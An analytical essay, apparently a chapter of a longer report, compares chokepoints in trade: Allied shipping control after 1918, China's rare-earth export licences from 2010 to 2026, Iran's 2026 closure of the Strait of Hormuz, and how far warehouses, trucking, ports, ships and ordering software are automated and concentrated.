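The Council lost most of its power as soon as the fighting stopped in November 1918. Its influence had depended on ships being scarcer than anything else the Allies needed. After the armistice, half of Europe could not pay for food, so money mattered more than ships, and the Allies no longer had a common enemy to justify the sacrifices.

The Council's officials had foreseen this and proposed turning the Council into a general economic council for the transition to peace. Britain put the idea to its allies two days after the armistice. The American government refused because it wanted the wartime organisations to end. The Allies set up a very similar body, the Supreme Economic Council, in February 1919, and the shipping council dissolved in April. Salter thought the delay had kept German ships idle for months and postponed food deliveries to Germany from January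 to April.

Britain also made new shipping agreements with France and Italy. It guaranteed each of them a certain amount of shipping at a maximum price, but no longer had a say in what they imported.

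## Chinese export licences for rare earths, 2010 to 2026

Since April 2025, exporting the heavy rare earths used in the strongest magnets from China has required a licence from its commerce ministry. This gives the ministry a power similar to the one the Allies used in the First World War, when they rationed neutral countries by estimating what each one needed and letting in no more. Some analysts doubt that this power is worth much, partly because of how buyers responded when China restricted rare earths in 2010.

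### Why refining matters more than ore

Many countries have rare-earth ore. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements*, China holds about half of the world's reserves and Brazil nearly a quarter. China's share is much larger at the stages after mining.

| Stage | China's share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | 69% | 2025 |
| Mining, the four magnet rare earths | 60% | 2024 |
| Refining | 85% | 2025 |
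| Magnet making (sintered magnets) | 94% | 2024 |

The first figure uses American government data from Investing News Network's *Discover the Top 10 Countries Leading Rare Earth Metal Production* (2026). The refining figure comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). That share was above 90% in 2023, but new American projects and higher output in Malaysia have reduced it.

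A country can mine rare earth ore without having any say over who gets the refined metal. Myanmar mined more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, but for decades it has sent its raw material to China for refining.

Competing plants are also expensive. The IEA estimates that a critical-minerals refinery outside the leading country costs between 20% and more than 150% extra to build, and about 50% extra to run. Only one supplier outside China sells equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a process that improves the performance of magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

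The Chinese state closely controls its domestic rare-earth industry, though illegal mining continues. It has set mining quotas since 2006 and checks compliance using satellite photographs, video surveillance and invoices. By February 2024 it had given one state-owned group the whole quota for the clay deposits that supply heavy rare earths. Since 2025, firms have had to log all flows of rare-earth products in a national database.

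### Japan in 2010

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Rare-earth shipments to Japan then faltered, and many people concluded that China had imposed an embargo. Chinese officials denied it.

China was also limiting exports to every country that year. The IEA attributes the supply shock to quotas and licensing, and The Business Times' *The rare-earth game* also blames general quotas. These limits would have hurt Japan badly even if China had not singled it out, because Japan had a large magnet industry, which made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005. Officials could also have held up Japanese orders on top of the quotas. But the price rise that followed is poor evidence of an embargo against one country, since buyers elsewhere faced it too.

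Prices of some elements rose about tenfold. Manufacturers redesigned products to use less of the expensive elements and looked for other suppliers. The Japanese government helped by financing new sources and working with industry to reduce demand. The IEA reports that Japan's total demand for rare earths is now 30% lower than in 2010, and Hindustan Times reports that Japan's dependence on China fell from roughly 90% to about 60%. If both figures are right and cover the same materials, Japan's purchases from China fell by more than half.

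The World Trade Organization eventually ruled against the Chinese controls, and China removed them. Prices had fallen by then, which helped manufacturers but hurt anyone who had invested in a new source. The American company Molycorp, which had spent heavily to revive a California mine, Mountain Pass, that closed in 2002, went bankrupt in 2015.

The episode is good evidence that buyers adapt to a shortage, but much weaker evidence about whether cutting off one country wins concessions, because it is unclear whether China tried to cut one off.

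### How the 2025 licences work

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and customs administration announced the present system on 4 April 2025 in *Announcement No.18 of 2025*. The controls cover seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, along with their compounds, alloys and magnets. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most magnets, is not on the list. But manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium to many high-performance magnets so they keep their strength in hot motors, which brings those magnets under the controls.

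The exporter has to apply for the licence (Sopcisak, 2025, *China Imposes Export Controls on Medium and Heavy Rare Earth Materials*). A foreign carmaker may therefore depend on a firm several steps up its supply chain to apply.

Applicants have to explain who will use the goods and for what. The German manufacturer Bosch said its suppliers had to hand over detailed business and factory data to get approval, according to Hindustan Times. From these applications, Chinese licensing officials learn how much foreign firms need and what they are making, an example of the panopticon effect.

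China's licensing rules leave officials to decide who receives an export licence and how quickly, so they can treat two buyers of the same magnet differently because of their country, business or intended use. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) presents the country's tighter oversight of mineral exports as rules-based management that safeguards strategic resources.

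### Missing magnets and stopped factories

The licence requirement took effect immediately, before officials had processed any applications. Carmakers kept very small stocks, so the delays soon affected their factories. In May 2025 Ford stopped building the Explorer in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

The magnets were a tiny part of the cost of these vehicles. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Ford could have paid far more for the magnets, but that would not have got it a licence any sooner. Elliott and Jackson describe this kind of short-run loss, in which the lack of a cheap part stops production of an expensive product.

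The disruption is barely visible in annual trade figures. China exported 58,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2024 and 57,000 in 2025. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, although China held back shipments to the United States and, from January, Japan.

In 2025 some of the controlled rare earths cost up to six times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). In 2026 dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much. European magnet makers therefore remain at a cost disadvantage against Chinese competitors even when they get their licences.

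### October 2025: restricting the alternatives

On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which added five elements to the list, including holmium. Magnet makers had been trying to use holmium in place of the elements restricted in April, so the new controls threatened their supply of the substitute as well.

China also restricted equipment for milling, separating and refining rare earths. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*, a Turkish report, adds that the controls covered technology for assembling, repairing and upgrading production lines. A country building its own refinery could have needed China's permission to equip and maintain it.

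The rule on foreign-made goods applied where Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of a product's value. It also barred licences for military users, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a Romanian report based on the Spanish news agency EFE.

In the economic models, a supplier gains most when it controls its customers' alternatives as well as its own product. China attempted this within one industry with its October package. Most of the package never took effect, and it would have been hard to enforce because Chinese officials would have had to trace small quantities of material through factories abroad.

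### What China gained in the talks

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025, China suspended the October controls for a year. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report, gives the White House's account of the deal. China would issue general licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, and the United States would hold back some tariffs, including an extra 100% tariff due that month.

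China's clearest gain was probably a one-year delay to a US rule that extended export restrictions to companies more than half owned by blacklisted firms. The United States also cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, but the two governments were bargaining over several other matters, so it is hard to tell how much of the cut was due to rare earths.

Much of the deal only reversed recent moves. Washington had announced the ownership rule on 29 September, ten days before China announced its controls, and the 100% tariff was retaliation. But China kept the April licences, which had already stopped factories, and suspended for a year a set of rules that mostly had not yet taken effect.

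The two presidents met several more times in 2026. In August, the month before their Washington summit, Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes, 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). One month's figure is not enough to tell whether officials were applying pressure, because orders also vary.

In November the governments were still negotiating an extension of their truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. China meanwhile extended each of its suspensions by only two months. The table shows the status of the main controls at the end of November 2026, according to reports by Voice of America and The Straits Times.

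| Control | State |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven heavy rare earths and related magnets | In force |
| Wider controls of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences |
| Ban on exports to American military users | In force |

The short extensions give China regular opportunities to ask for something in return.

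### Japan in 2026

In January 2026 China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It did not name the products, but rare earths are on its dual-use list.

Hindustan Times reports that by July Japan had received no Chinese dysprosium oxide for nine months in a row, and links the shortage to a diplomatic rupture. The gap must have begun in late 2025, before the January measure. The figures alone cannot rule out a fall in orders, but Chinese officials may already have been leaving licence applications unanswered. If so, China was withholding one material from Japan while still supplying other countries.

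Japan had prepared for such a threat for longer than almost any other country. Its average dependence on China fell to 60%, but it could still depend heavily on China for a single element. Dysprosium matters especially to Japanese magnet makers because they specialise in high-performance magnets. Japan has kept reserves of rare metals since 1983, which have probably reduced the harm.

### Why rationing can last longer than an embargo

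A buyer that still receives most of its orders has less reason to pay for an alternative. In a made-up example, a carmaker spends $10 million a year on Chinese magnets and could buy them elsewhere for $15 million. If it expected an embargo that would cost it $1 billion in lost production, it would pay the extra $5 million a year. If it expected only one late licence every ten years, causing a $20 million stoppage, its expected loss would be $2 million a year, so staying with the Chinese supplier would be cheaper.

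Investors in a new refinery need customers who will commit to buying for years, and these are hard to find while Chinese material is cheap and mostly available. The American government dealt with this in 2025 by guaranteeing MP Materials, which now operates the Mountain Pass mine, a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, roughly double the market price at the time.

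Selective licensing can also divide buyers, because China can restore supply to one country while withholding it from another, which makes it harder for them to agree on a joint response. A European firm that is getting its magnets has little reason to pay for a new plant just because a Japanese competitor can't get dysprosium. In the economic models, restraint also helps keep customers dependent, provided they expect it to continue.

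Not all buyers have stayed with Chinese suppliers under the licences so far. Magnets made outside China still sold at a substantial premium after Chinese exports recovered in 2025, so some buyers were paying for security of supply. Public finance commitments for critical minerals in advanced economies reached about $65 billion that year, more than four times the 2023 figure, although governments have yet to pay out much of it. Rationing seems to weaken the incentive to diversify, but less than two years of experience is too little to tell by how much.

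### The case that the threat is overrated

*The rare-earth game*, an article in The Business Times, calls an embargo "a one-shot weapon with limited effects". It argues that an embargo would raise prices, and that buyers would then redesign products and find other supplies, as they did after 2010. China could do serious harm once but would have much less leverage afterwards, so it has little incentive to try. The article predicts that China will keep licensing most civilian exports while retaining the ability to delay selected shipments.

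This is a reason not to expect an embargo, but China could still win smaller concessions. It secured a delay of the American ownership rule without cutting off all supplies.

The same article recommends stockpiles as cheap protection. Chinese officials can question unusually large orders, but they cannot tell from licence applications which purchases by hundreds of thousands of Western firms are for storage and which are for production. A controller that ran the buyers' inventory software could tell the difference.

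*Are China's rare earths really a potent weapon?*, published in The Business Times, argues that restrictions would cost the West far less than many fear, because other supplies could cover the most valuable uses. According to IEA figures, the magnets that China exported in 2025 would be enough for 61 million conventional cars or 6,400 offshore wind turbines. One turbine therefore needs about as much magnet material as 9,500 cars, so rationing that delayed a few turbines could keep a car factory running for weeks. A plant would still have to turn that material into the right magnets, and carmakers would have to qualify them.

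David Kemp's *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, published by C3 Solutions, argues that China dominates critical-minerals industries mainly because of specialisation, domestic industrial policy and the West's retreat from polluting work. It argues that if China withheld the minerals, it would lose much of the benefit it built the industry to obtain. Kemp also points out that China's controls have overwhelmingly been responses to restrictions by the United States and its allies. The sequence of events in 2025 supports him, but the pressure on Japan followed a diplomatic dispute, so a country cannot be sure of avoiding the controls merely by leaving trade with China unrestricted.

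### What the $6.5 trillion estimate measures

The IEA's $6.5 trillion estimate is compatible with these arguments because it measures exposure. It is the sales revenue that would be exposed if China refused every licence under the October rules. The IEA's analysts worked out how many cars, phones, aircraft and other products use the rare-earth magnets demanded outside China, then multiplied the number of products by their prices.

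A car's full price therefore counts as exposed because the car contains a magnet worth a small fraction of that price. Road vehicles make up much of the total, and cars and similar automotive products alone account for more than $3 trillion. The IEA says the total is equivalent to almost 10% of the GDP of all countries outside China, but sales, like gross output, are not directly comparable with GDP.

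The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out services that depend on the products, such as cloud computing. The IEA thinks including them could make the total loss several times larger.

The estimate, about $125 billion a week, may be a reasonable guide to lost sales during a short, complete cut-off after stocks had run out. It is a poor guide to losses over a whole year because firms would adapt, as German firms did when they lost Russian gas, although gas users can often change supplier more easily than motor makers can.

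The IEA calculates that countries other than China and Myanmar can still meet only 14% of their demand for magnets from their existing plants. That might be enough for some defence equipment and data centres, but hardly for the whole car industry.

The IEA and the sceptics largely agree on using stockpiles. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. Even if the $6.5 trillion loss estimate were a hundred times too high, preventing one such loss would be worth far more than the stockpile costs to operate.

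### China's share in 2035

China's share of rare-earth refining was 91% in 2024, and the IEA projects that it will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule. In the simple cost formula used earlier, that fall would halve the potential damage from a complete cut-off, measured in logarithms. China would still be by far the largest refiner, but other countries' combined share would more than triple.

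Magnet making outside China is further behind than mining. Planned magnet production there would use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China are expected to produce in 2035. Some countries could therefore mine and refine their own rare earths and still have to buy the magnets from China.

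## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

China controls rare earths by granting or refusing licences. In 2026 Iran used force to gain control over the much larger flow of goods through the Strait of Hormuz, which lies between Iran and Oman and is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. *The Strait of Hormuz* (Ferragamo, 2026) reports that almost 21 million barrels of crude oil and petroleum products passed through it each day in the first half of 2025. Only some exporters inside the Gulf had pipelines to ports outside it, so comparing how exporters fared during the closure gives a rough measure of what an outside option is worth.

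### Closure and counter-blockade

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran retaliated by attacking ships and declaring the strait closed, and traffic fell by more than 95%, according to The Maritime Executive's *The Continuously Shifting Control of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). For the first weeks, Iran kept exporting about 2 million barrels of its own oil a day. Ferragamo cites a consultancy's estimate that the disruption was three times that of the 1973 embargo.

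On 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. A memorandum on 17 June provided for a 60-day ceasefire, during which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade. Like much of the Busan deal between the United States and China, these terms mostly reversed the two sides' recent moves. The truce collapsed on 8 July. President Trump restored the blockade on 14 July, and it was still in place in early December.

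Gulf oil exports recovered to 18.4 million barrels a day in October but were still 26% below their pre-war level, according to IEA figures in The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). Preliminary tracking data suggest that exports slipped slightly in November. By 3 December the fighting over the strait was the most intense since the summer, according to American officials cited in The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026).

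### What the pipelines were worth

The Maritime Executive compares exports in February, before the war, with exports in March.

| Exporter | Main pipeline around the strait | Fall in exports |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | East-West pipeline to Yanbu, on the Red Sea | 38% |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi Crude Oil Pipeline to Fujairah | 40% |
| Qatar | None | 80% |
| Kuwait | None | 81% |
| Iraq | None | 82% |

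Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, the two countries with pipelines, kept about three-fifths of their exports, while the others kept about a fifth. The two lost 4.2 million barrels a day together, but would have lost 8.8 million if their exports had fallen by 81%, as Kuwait's did. The difference is a rough estimate of the exports the pipelines saved, because some of the oil may have gone by pipeline before the war too.

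Iraq and Kuwait could not build a pipeline in a month, however much they were willing to pay. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had paid for theirs years earlier, when the strait was open and the pipelines looked less necessary.

But Iran and its allies could still disrupt exports through these pipelines. Iran struck Fujairah in May. In late July the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, announced a blockade of Saudi Arabia, which forced oil from Yanbu to go north through Egypt. An attack on the East-West pipeline in August stopped exports from Yanbu for a time, and the Saudis sent more oil through Hormuz again. Iran and the Houthis used missiles and threats to restrict alternatives to the strait, much as China had tried to restrict its customers' alternatives through licences for refining equipment.

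### How a few attacks stopped the ships

Iran could disrupt shipping without hitting every ship. On 1 March several of the mutual insurers known as P&I clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they would cancel certain war-risk policies in the Gulf. The clubs in their international group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going fleet against liabilities such as pollution and injuries to crew. Owners could still buy cover, but they had to negotiate it for each voyage (Schuler, 2026, *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages*). Most of the roughly 1,000 ships then in and around the Gulf stayed at anchor.

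RFE/RL's *Iran's Chokehold On Hormuz And The Limits Of Military Force* says the stoppage happened partly because insurers withdrew from much of the market. Lloyd's Market Association (2026) disputes this, saying that captains and owners stayed put because they thought the voyage too dangerous. In its survey, 88% of responding insurers were still willing to cover ships' hulls. The association represents insurers, and cover can be available at a price few owners would pay. Still, traffic did not return after Trump ordered government-backed insurance in early March, which fits the association's explanation.

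By then, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advisories to ships, had listed 23 attacks on commercial vessels and offshore installations in the region. About 138 vessels a day passed through the strait in 2025, so nearly 3,000 would normally have done so in the first three weeks of the war. Even if every attack had hit one of them, more than 99% would have got through. But trackers counted only 111 crossings by large cargo ships, though others may have crossed with their transponders off.

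A captain has good reason not to rely on that average, because there is a crew on board and the next attack is uncertain. If Iran can launch about the same number of missiles and drones regardless of traffic, each owner who keeps a ship in port also raises the risk for those that sail.

Mines and electronic interference added to the uncertainty. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies took 51 days to clear 907 mines off Kuwait, even with Iraqi maps of the minefields. Interference with satellite navigation affected more than 1,650 vessels on one day in March, and some ships' screens showed them on dry land.

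Iran therefore had a lot of control over transport, although it could not command the ships. It could stop traffic by frightening shipowners, but this was a poor way to decide which cargo went where.

### Permits, tolls and private deals

By mid-March Iran had moved from denying passage to letting selected ships through. Operators had to submit to vetting by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, then obtain a clearance code and accept an escort. Kuehne+Nagel's *Tehran’s ‘toll booth’ system is now controlling Hormuz traffic*, a reprint from the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, counts 26 crossings on the approved route since 13 March. Iran let through some Indian carriers of liquefied petroleum gas and signalled that it would admit ships linked to Japan, according to New Lines Magazine.

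At least two ships had paid for passage through the strait by 23 March, according to a Lloyd's List Intelligence finding reported in Iran International's *Ships pay passage through Iran’s ‘Toll Booth’* (2026). Reports that some fees were paid in Chinese yuan are less certain. Many ships got through by diplomacy. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Launches "Persian Gulf Strait Authority" to Administer Hormuz Tolls* (2026) reports that fraudsters also sold false passage papers for cryptocurrency.

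Iran set up the Persian Gulf Strait Authority on 5 May to issue permits. During the June truce, the authority still required every ship to get a permit and follow a route along Iran's coast. It also made Iranian insurance compulsory, which was free at first, but reserved the right to charge for it later, according to Fortune (2026). Iran had agreed to stop blocking the strait but was still trying to control which ships could pass.

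American financial power made passage harder to sell. The US Treasury put sanctions on the authority, and an insurance broker told Argus Media that international war-risk policies bar ordinary ships from paying the Guards. A shipowner who paid for protection from Iranian missiles could therefore lose insurance cover or face American penalties.

Low traffic also limited toll revenue. *The US Blockade of Hormuz*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that tolls could not replace the income from the roughly 1.5 million barrels a day that Iran stood to lose in exports. At $90 a barrel, that oil would be worth $135 million a day. To make up the loss, Iran would have to charge each ship $9 million if 15 crossed each day, or about $1 million if the normal 138 did. Iran therefore needed ships to return before it could earn much from tolls. RUSI points out that this could reverse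 the two sides' roles, with Iran encouraging traffic on its own terms and the United States restricting it.

### Two explanations for the recovery

On one account, military protection and rerouting ended much of Iran's control over the strait. According to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026), US Central Command said on 25 October that it had cleared the main shipping lanes of mines and that more than 3,000 vessels had crossed with American support. Tankers keep to the Omani side and switch off their transponders, which denies Iran some of the information it needs to choose targets. Exporters have also moved more crude in smaller tankers, perhaps because Iran has been aiming at the largest ones.

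Crossing the strait is still dangerous. JMIC figures in Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) show that 17 tankers were hit from 1 to 26 November. Tracking data in UA.News' *More than 26 tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz daily* show that more than 26 tankers a day crossed during most of that period. Together the figures imply that about one crossing in 40 ended in a hit, a higher risk than ships would have faced in March if all of them had kept sailing. Owners probably sail now because freight rates are at record levels and they have escorts and government-backed insurance, not because Iran has lost the ability to hit them.

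On the other account, Iran allows the oil through. The analyst Trita Parsi says Iranian sources told him that some Gulf states had made private deals with Iran, and that these explain the recovery better than American military efforts do. He also relays speculation by Michelle Brohard, of the data company Kpler, that some countries may be paying a toll of up to 20% of a cargo's value. Parsi says he cannot verify the toll, and his Iranian sources have an obvious interest in claiming that Iran still controls the strait.

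Such a toll would make commercial sense. A 20% toll on 10 million barrels a day would bring in as much as selling 2 million barrels a day, which is about the volume of exports Iran loses to the blockade. An exporter would pay about $37 million for a supertanker carrying two million barrels, at late-November prices. An American official said that insurance for a single crossing had reached $64 million, although that is unlikely to be typical.

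The traffic figures support the first account. The US Navy recorded 128 assisted crossings from 22 to 25 November, or 32 a day, while trackers saw only three unassisted commercial crossings by ships with their transponders on. These counts do not cover all traffic, but they show little sign of a large separate flow under Iranian permits. On 17 November, an attack killed a crew member on a ship owned by the Emirati state oil company's shipping arm. If Iran was responsible, which nobody has independently established, the Emirates either had not bought safe passage or had bought it and not received it.

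However, a private deal could simply require Iran not to fire on certain escorted tankers, and ship counts would not reveal that. Parsi adds that Iran may want markets to believe the strait is open so that a sudden closure shocks them more. This claim is hard to test because it is consistent with both high and low traffic.

### Crude came back faster than diesel

In October, Gulf crude exports were at 82% of their pre-war volume, according to IEA figures in Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026). Exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were mostly still at about half their pre-war volume. The bypass pipelines and the tanker shuttle through the strait mainly helped crude, and a record number of tankers had switched from carrying diesel and petrol to carrying crude.

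North Sea crude fell from $136 a barrel in early October to around $93 in mid-November, but European diesel still cost 77% more than before the war, partly because attacks on Russian energy facilities had also reduced supplies. Buyers who could get crude from Brazil or Guyana still needed a refinery with spare capacity to turn it into diesel. As with rare earths, a shortage of processing capacity was harder to get around than a shortage of the raw material.

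The IEA expects the oil market to be in surplus in the fourth quarter, partly because buyers have replaced some of the oil they lost and partly because they are using less. World demand is set to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026, in part because high prices have forced people to cut back. Governments have also drawn heavily on emergency stocks, and the American reserve is at its lowest level since 1982. Those stocks will help less if Iran fully closes the strait again soon.

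### When both sides can block exports

At the start of the war, Iran could export while its neighbours could not. By autumn its neighbours were exporting most of their crude, and the blockade had stopped nearly all of Iran's exports. A blockaded oil producer first fills its storage and then has to shut wells, which can damage them permanently. Iran also lost seaborne imports that toll revenue could not replace. In April, *For Iran, Hormuz Is More a Weakness Than a Weapon* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) argued that the strait left Iran itself exposed, and the later collapse of Iran's exports supports that view.

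Even so, the blockade had not made Iran give in by early December. Iran was offering to open the strait within two days if the United States lifted the blockade, exempted Iranian oil sales from sanctions and released frozen funds, according to UA.News' *Brent oil rises nearly 5% after Iran's statements on mines near Hormuz*. Washington had not publicly accepted any of these conditions. Each side could impose large losses on the other, but neither had won a lasting concession by doing so.

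Restoring control of a passage can take much more force than contesting it. According to RFE/RL's analysis, escorts would require roughly two warships per tanker, plus constant drone patrols. Iran needs only an occasional hit to keep insurance and freight expensive, so it can keep that leverage even if it loses control of the strait. It has less to gain from carrying out its larger threats, such as destroying Gulf oil terminals. RUSI notes that such an attack would use up a bargaining chip, because Iran could not offer to undo the damage in return for a concession.

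Gulf exporters are also likely to prepare for another closure. The consultant Amrita Sen expects the Saudi and Emirati state oil companies to store more oil near their customers, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). The stored oil would give buyers more time before a closure caused shortages.

The counter-blockade worked as well as it did because Iran exports oil by sea from known ports. A company that controlled logistics software in many countries might have no comparable exports for a navy to stop. Its opponents would have to cut off its revenue, arrest its staff, or take over the equipment it controlled and run it without the company's help.

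## Automated logistics in use: how much there is and who runs it

Iran could stop ships from sailing but could not choose where they took their cargo. A controller of automated logistics could in principle do both, if machines carried enough of the world's goods and were run from one place. At the end of 2026, driverless trucks and crewless ships carry a tiny share of freight. Software that allocates goods is much more widespread, and Amazon's marketplace is the best-documented example of how a company can use it.

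### Warehouse robots

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, at a warehouse in Japan. It had about 1.56 million employees at the time, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), and GeekWire puts the number working in Amazon's warehouses at about 1.2 million. In 2023 its logistics arm processed 5.9 billion orders, about 16 million a day.

A program called DeepFleet directs the robots around each building, and Amazon says it shortens their travel times by 10%. The software only handles dispatch. Faster routes from shelf to packing station give a company leverage only if it also decides whose goods to store and sell.

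Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012 and now designs and builds its robots in-house (Fortune, 2025), so it can change what they do without a vendor's consent. Most other warehouse operators buy their robots from specialists such as AutoStore, Symbotic or Geek+, and depend on those companies for spare parts and updates.

More robots also need more people to look after them. At a new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, the robotics require 30% more staff in maintenance, reliability and engineering, according to an Amazon statement in Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

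### Driverless trucks

Aurora Innovation, an American company that makes self-driving systems for trucks, began driverless freight runs in Texas in April 2025. In February 2026 it expanded from three routes to ten. The longest route is about 1,000 miles, from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which is farther than one driver may legally go without a long rest. By June its trucks had driven 440,000 miles, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026).

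Aurora's driverless fleet is still small. In late October the company expected to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. It planned to be building 20 a week by early December, which would add about 80 that month, so whether it could reach 200 depended on how many were already running. Aurora earned $3 million in revenue and lost $234 million in the third quarter, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

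Paxton says that trucks move more than 30 million tons of goods a day in the United States. Two hundred driverless trucks, each carrying one 20-ton load a day, would move 4,000 tons, or about 0.01% of the total. Aurora has said it expects 30,000 trucks by 2030. At one load a day each, those would move 2% of the total, or 4% if running day and night let them carry twice as much. Even if Aurora met its forecast, shippers would therefore still have plenty of other trucks, though perhaps not on every route.

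Aurora's trucks, which its chief executive describes as having "nobody behind the wheel", can still have someone aboard. In 2025 an observer rode along at the request of one of Aurora's partners. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* describes the company's plan for a new fleet, built on International Motors trucks, that would not need an observer. Aurora launched its second-generation trucks in the late summer of 2026.

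People also do much of the work around the driving. Someone has to drive a new route once so the software can map it. In February, Aurora was still supervising its deliveries to several customers' own sites. It reported that bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, although its newer software can handle rain, fog and heavy wind.

Regulators can also hold up a fleet. American rules required the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles, which a truck without a driver can't do. In October 2026 the federal regulator let driverless trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of independent truckers and safety groups.

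Besides Aurora, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) covers Kodiak, another American developer, and a service that Volvo and its partners have launched in Texas. If the business grows, control of the software could become more concentrated than ownership of the trucks. Charger Logistics has agreed to own and operate 500 trucks that use Aurora's system, and Hirschbach Motor Lines has agreed to buy another 500. The carriers would choose their customers and loads, but Aurora's software would drive both fleets. Whether a vendor could stop the trucks against their owners' wishes depends on its remote access to them.

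### Container terminals

Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, and a few dozen now operate around the world, including a very large one at Yangshan in Shanghai. Typically, driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage yard, where automated cranes stack them. People often still operate the quay cranes, sometimes from an office. They also fasten and unfasten the containers on deck, repair the machines and deal with anything the software can't.

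The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. Where that is true, shippers have little reason to switch from conventional ports to automated ones, so automation by itself does not make a port harder to replace.

A small number of companies run terminals in many countries, including PSA of Singapore, DP World of Dubai, Hutchison Ports of Hong Kong and APM Terminals, which belongs to the Danish shipping group Maersk. Hundreds of terminals also use the same program, N4 from the American company Kaleris, to plan where containers go and which machine moves them. However, each terminal runs its own installation with its own rules, so reordering cargo across all of them would require access to every installation and the ability to override local staff.

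### Ships and the new code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, which is voluntary and applies only to cargo ships, took effect on 1 July. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

*IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) explains the four degrees of autonomy that the code covers. At the first, a crew sails the ship with help from automated systems. At the second, someone operates the ship remotely with seafarers on board. At the third, someone operates it remotely with nobody on board. At the fourth, the ship's own systems determine what it does.

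Few commercial ships have reached the last two degrees of autonomy, although trials are increasing, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) sees the industry shifting its attention from fully unmanned ships to supervised ones. Kei is a vice-president of ABS, an American organisation that certifies ships.

Under the code, every ship must still have a master with overall responsibility, but the master need not be on board. This could change who can influence the master. A captain at sea answers to the owner and the charterer, and usually has a crew who can steer the ship. If masters worked from remote operations centres, whoever controlled a centre, or the state where it was located, might be able to redirect many ships at once, though too few such ships exist for this to matter yet.

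### Software that places orders

Retailers have let computers reorder routine goods for decades. A program compares stock with expected sales and sends the supplier an order, and staff review only the exceptions. Amazon went further in the 2010s with a project called "Hands off the wheel". Bloomberg reported in 2018 that algorithms had taken over much of the forecasting, ordering and price negotiation that Amazon's retail staff used to do.

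The extent of this automation is harder to measure than the size of a truck fleet, because whether a person must approve an order is often a software setting. The same program may send orders for cardboard boxes automatically but hold an order for a million dollars' worth of chips until a manager signs it. Each company decides which orders need approval.

Large companies tend to buy planning systems from a short list of vendors that includes SAP, Oracle, Blue Yonder, Kinaxis and o9. In November 2024, criminals attacked Blue Yonder with ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. The British supermarket chain Morrisons had trouble delivering fresh food to its shops, and Starbucks had to record its American staff's hours by hand.

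The attack showed that a failure at one vendor can disrupt companies that have nothing else in common. Its effects were limited, however, as Morrisons fell back on other systems and Starbucks still paid its staff. The attackers denied service but did not direct anyone's goods, which would have required them to understand each customer's stocks, contracts and shops.

### How Amazon allocates access to customers

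Amazon's marketplace lets other firms sell to its customers. When several firms sell the same product, most buyers take the offer in the "Buy Box", the part of the page with the purchase button, and Amazon's software chooses which offer goes there.

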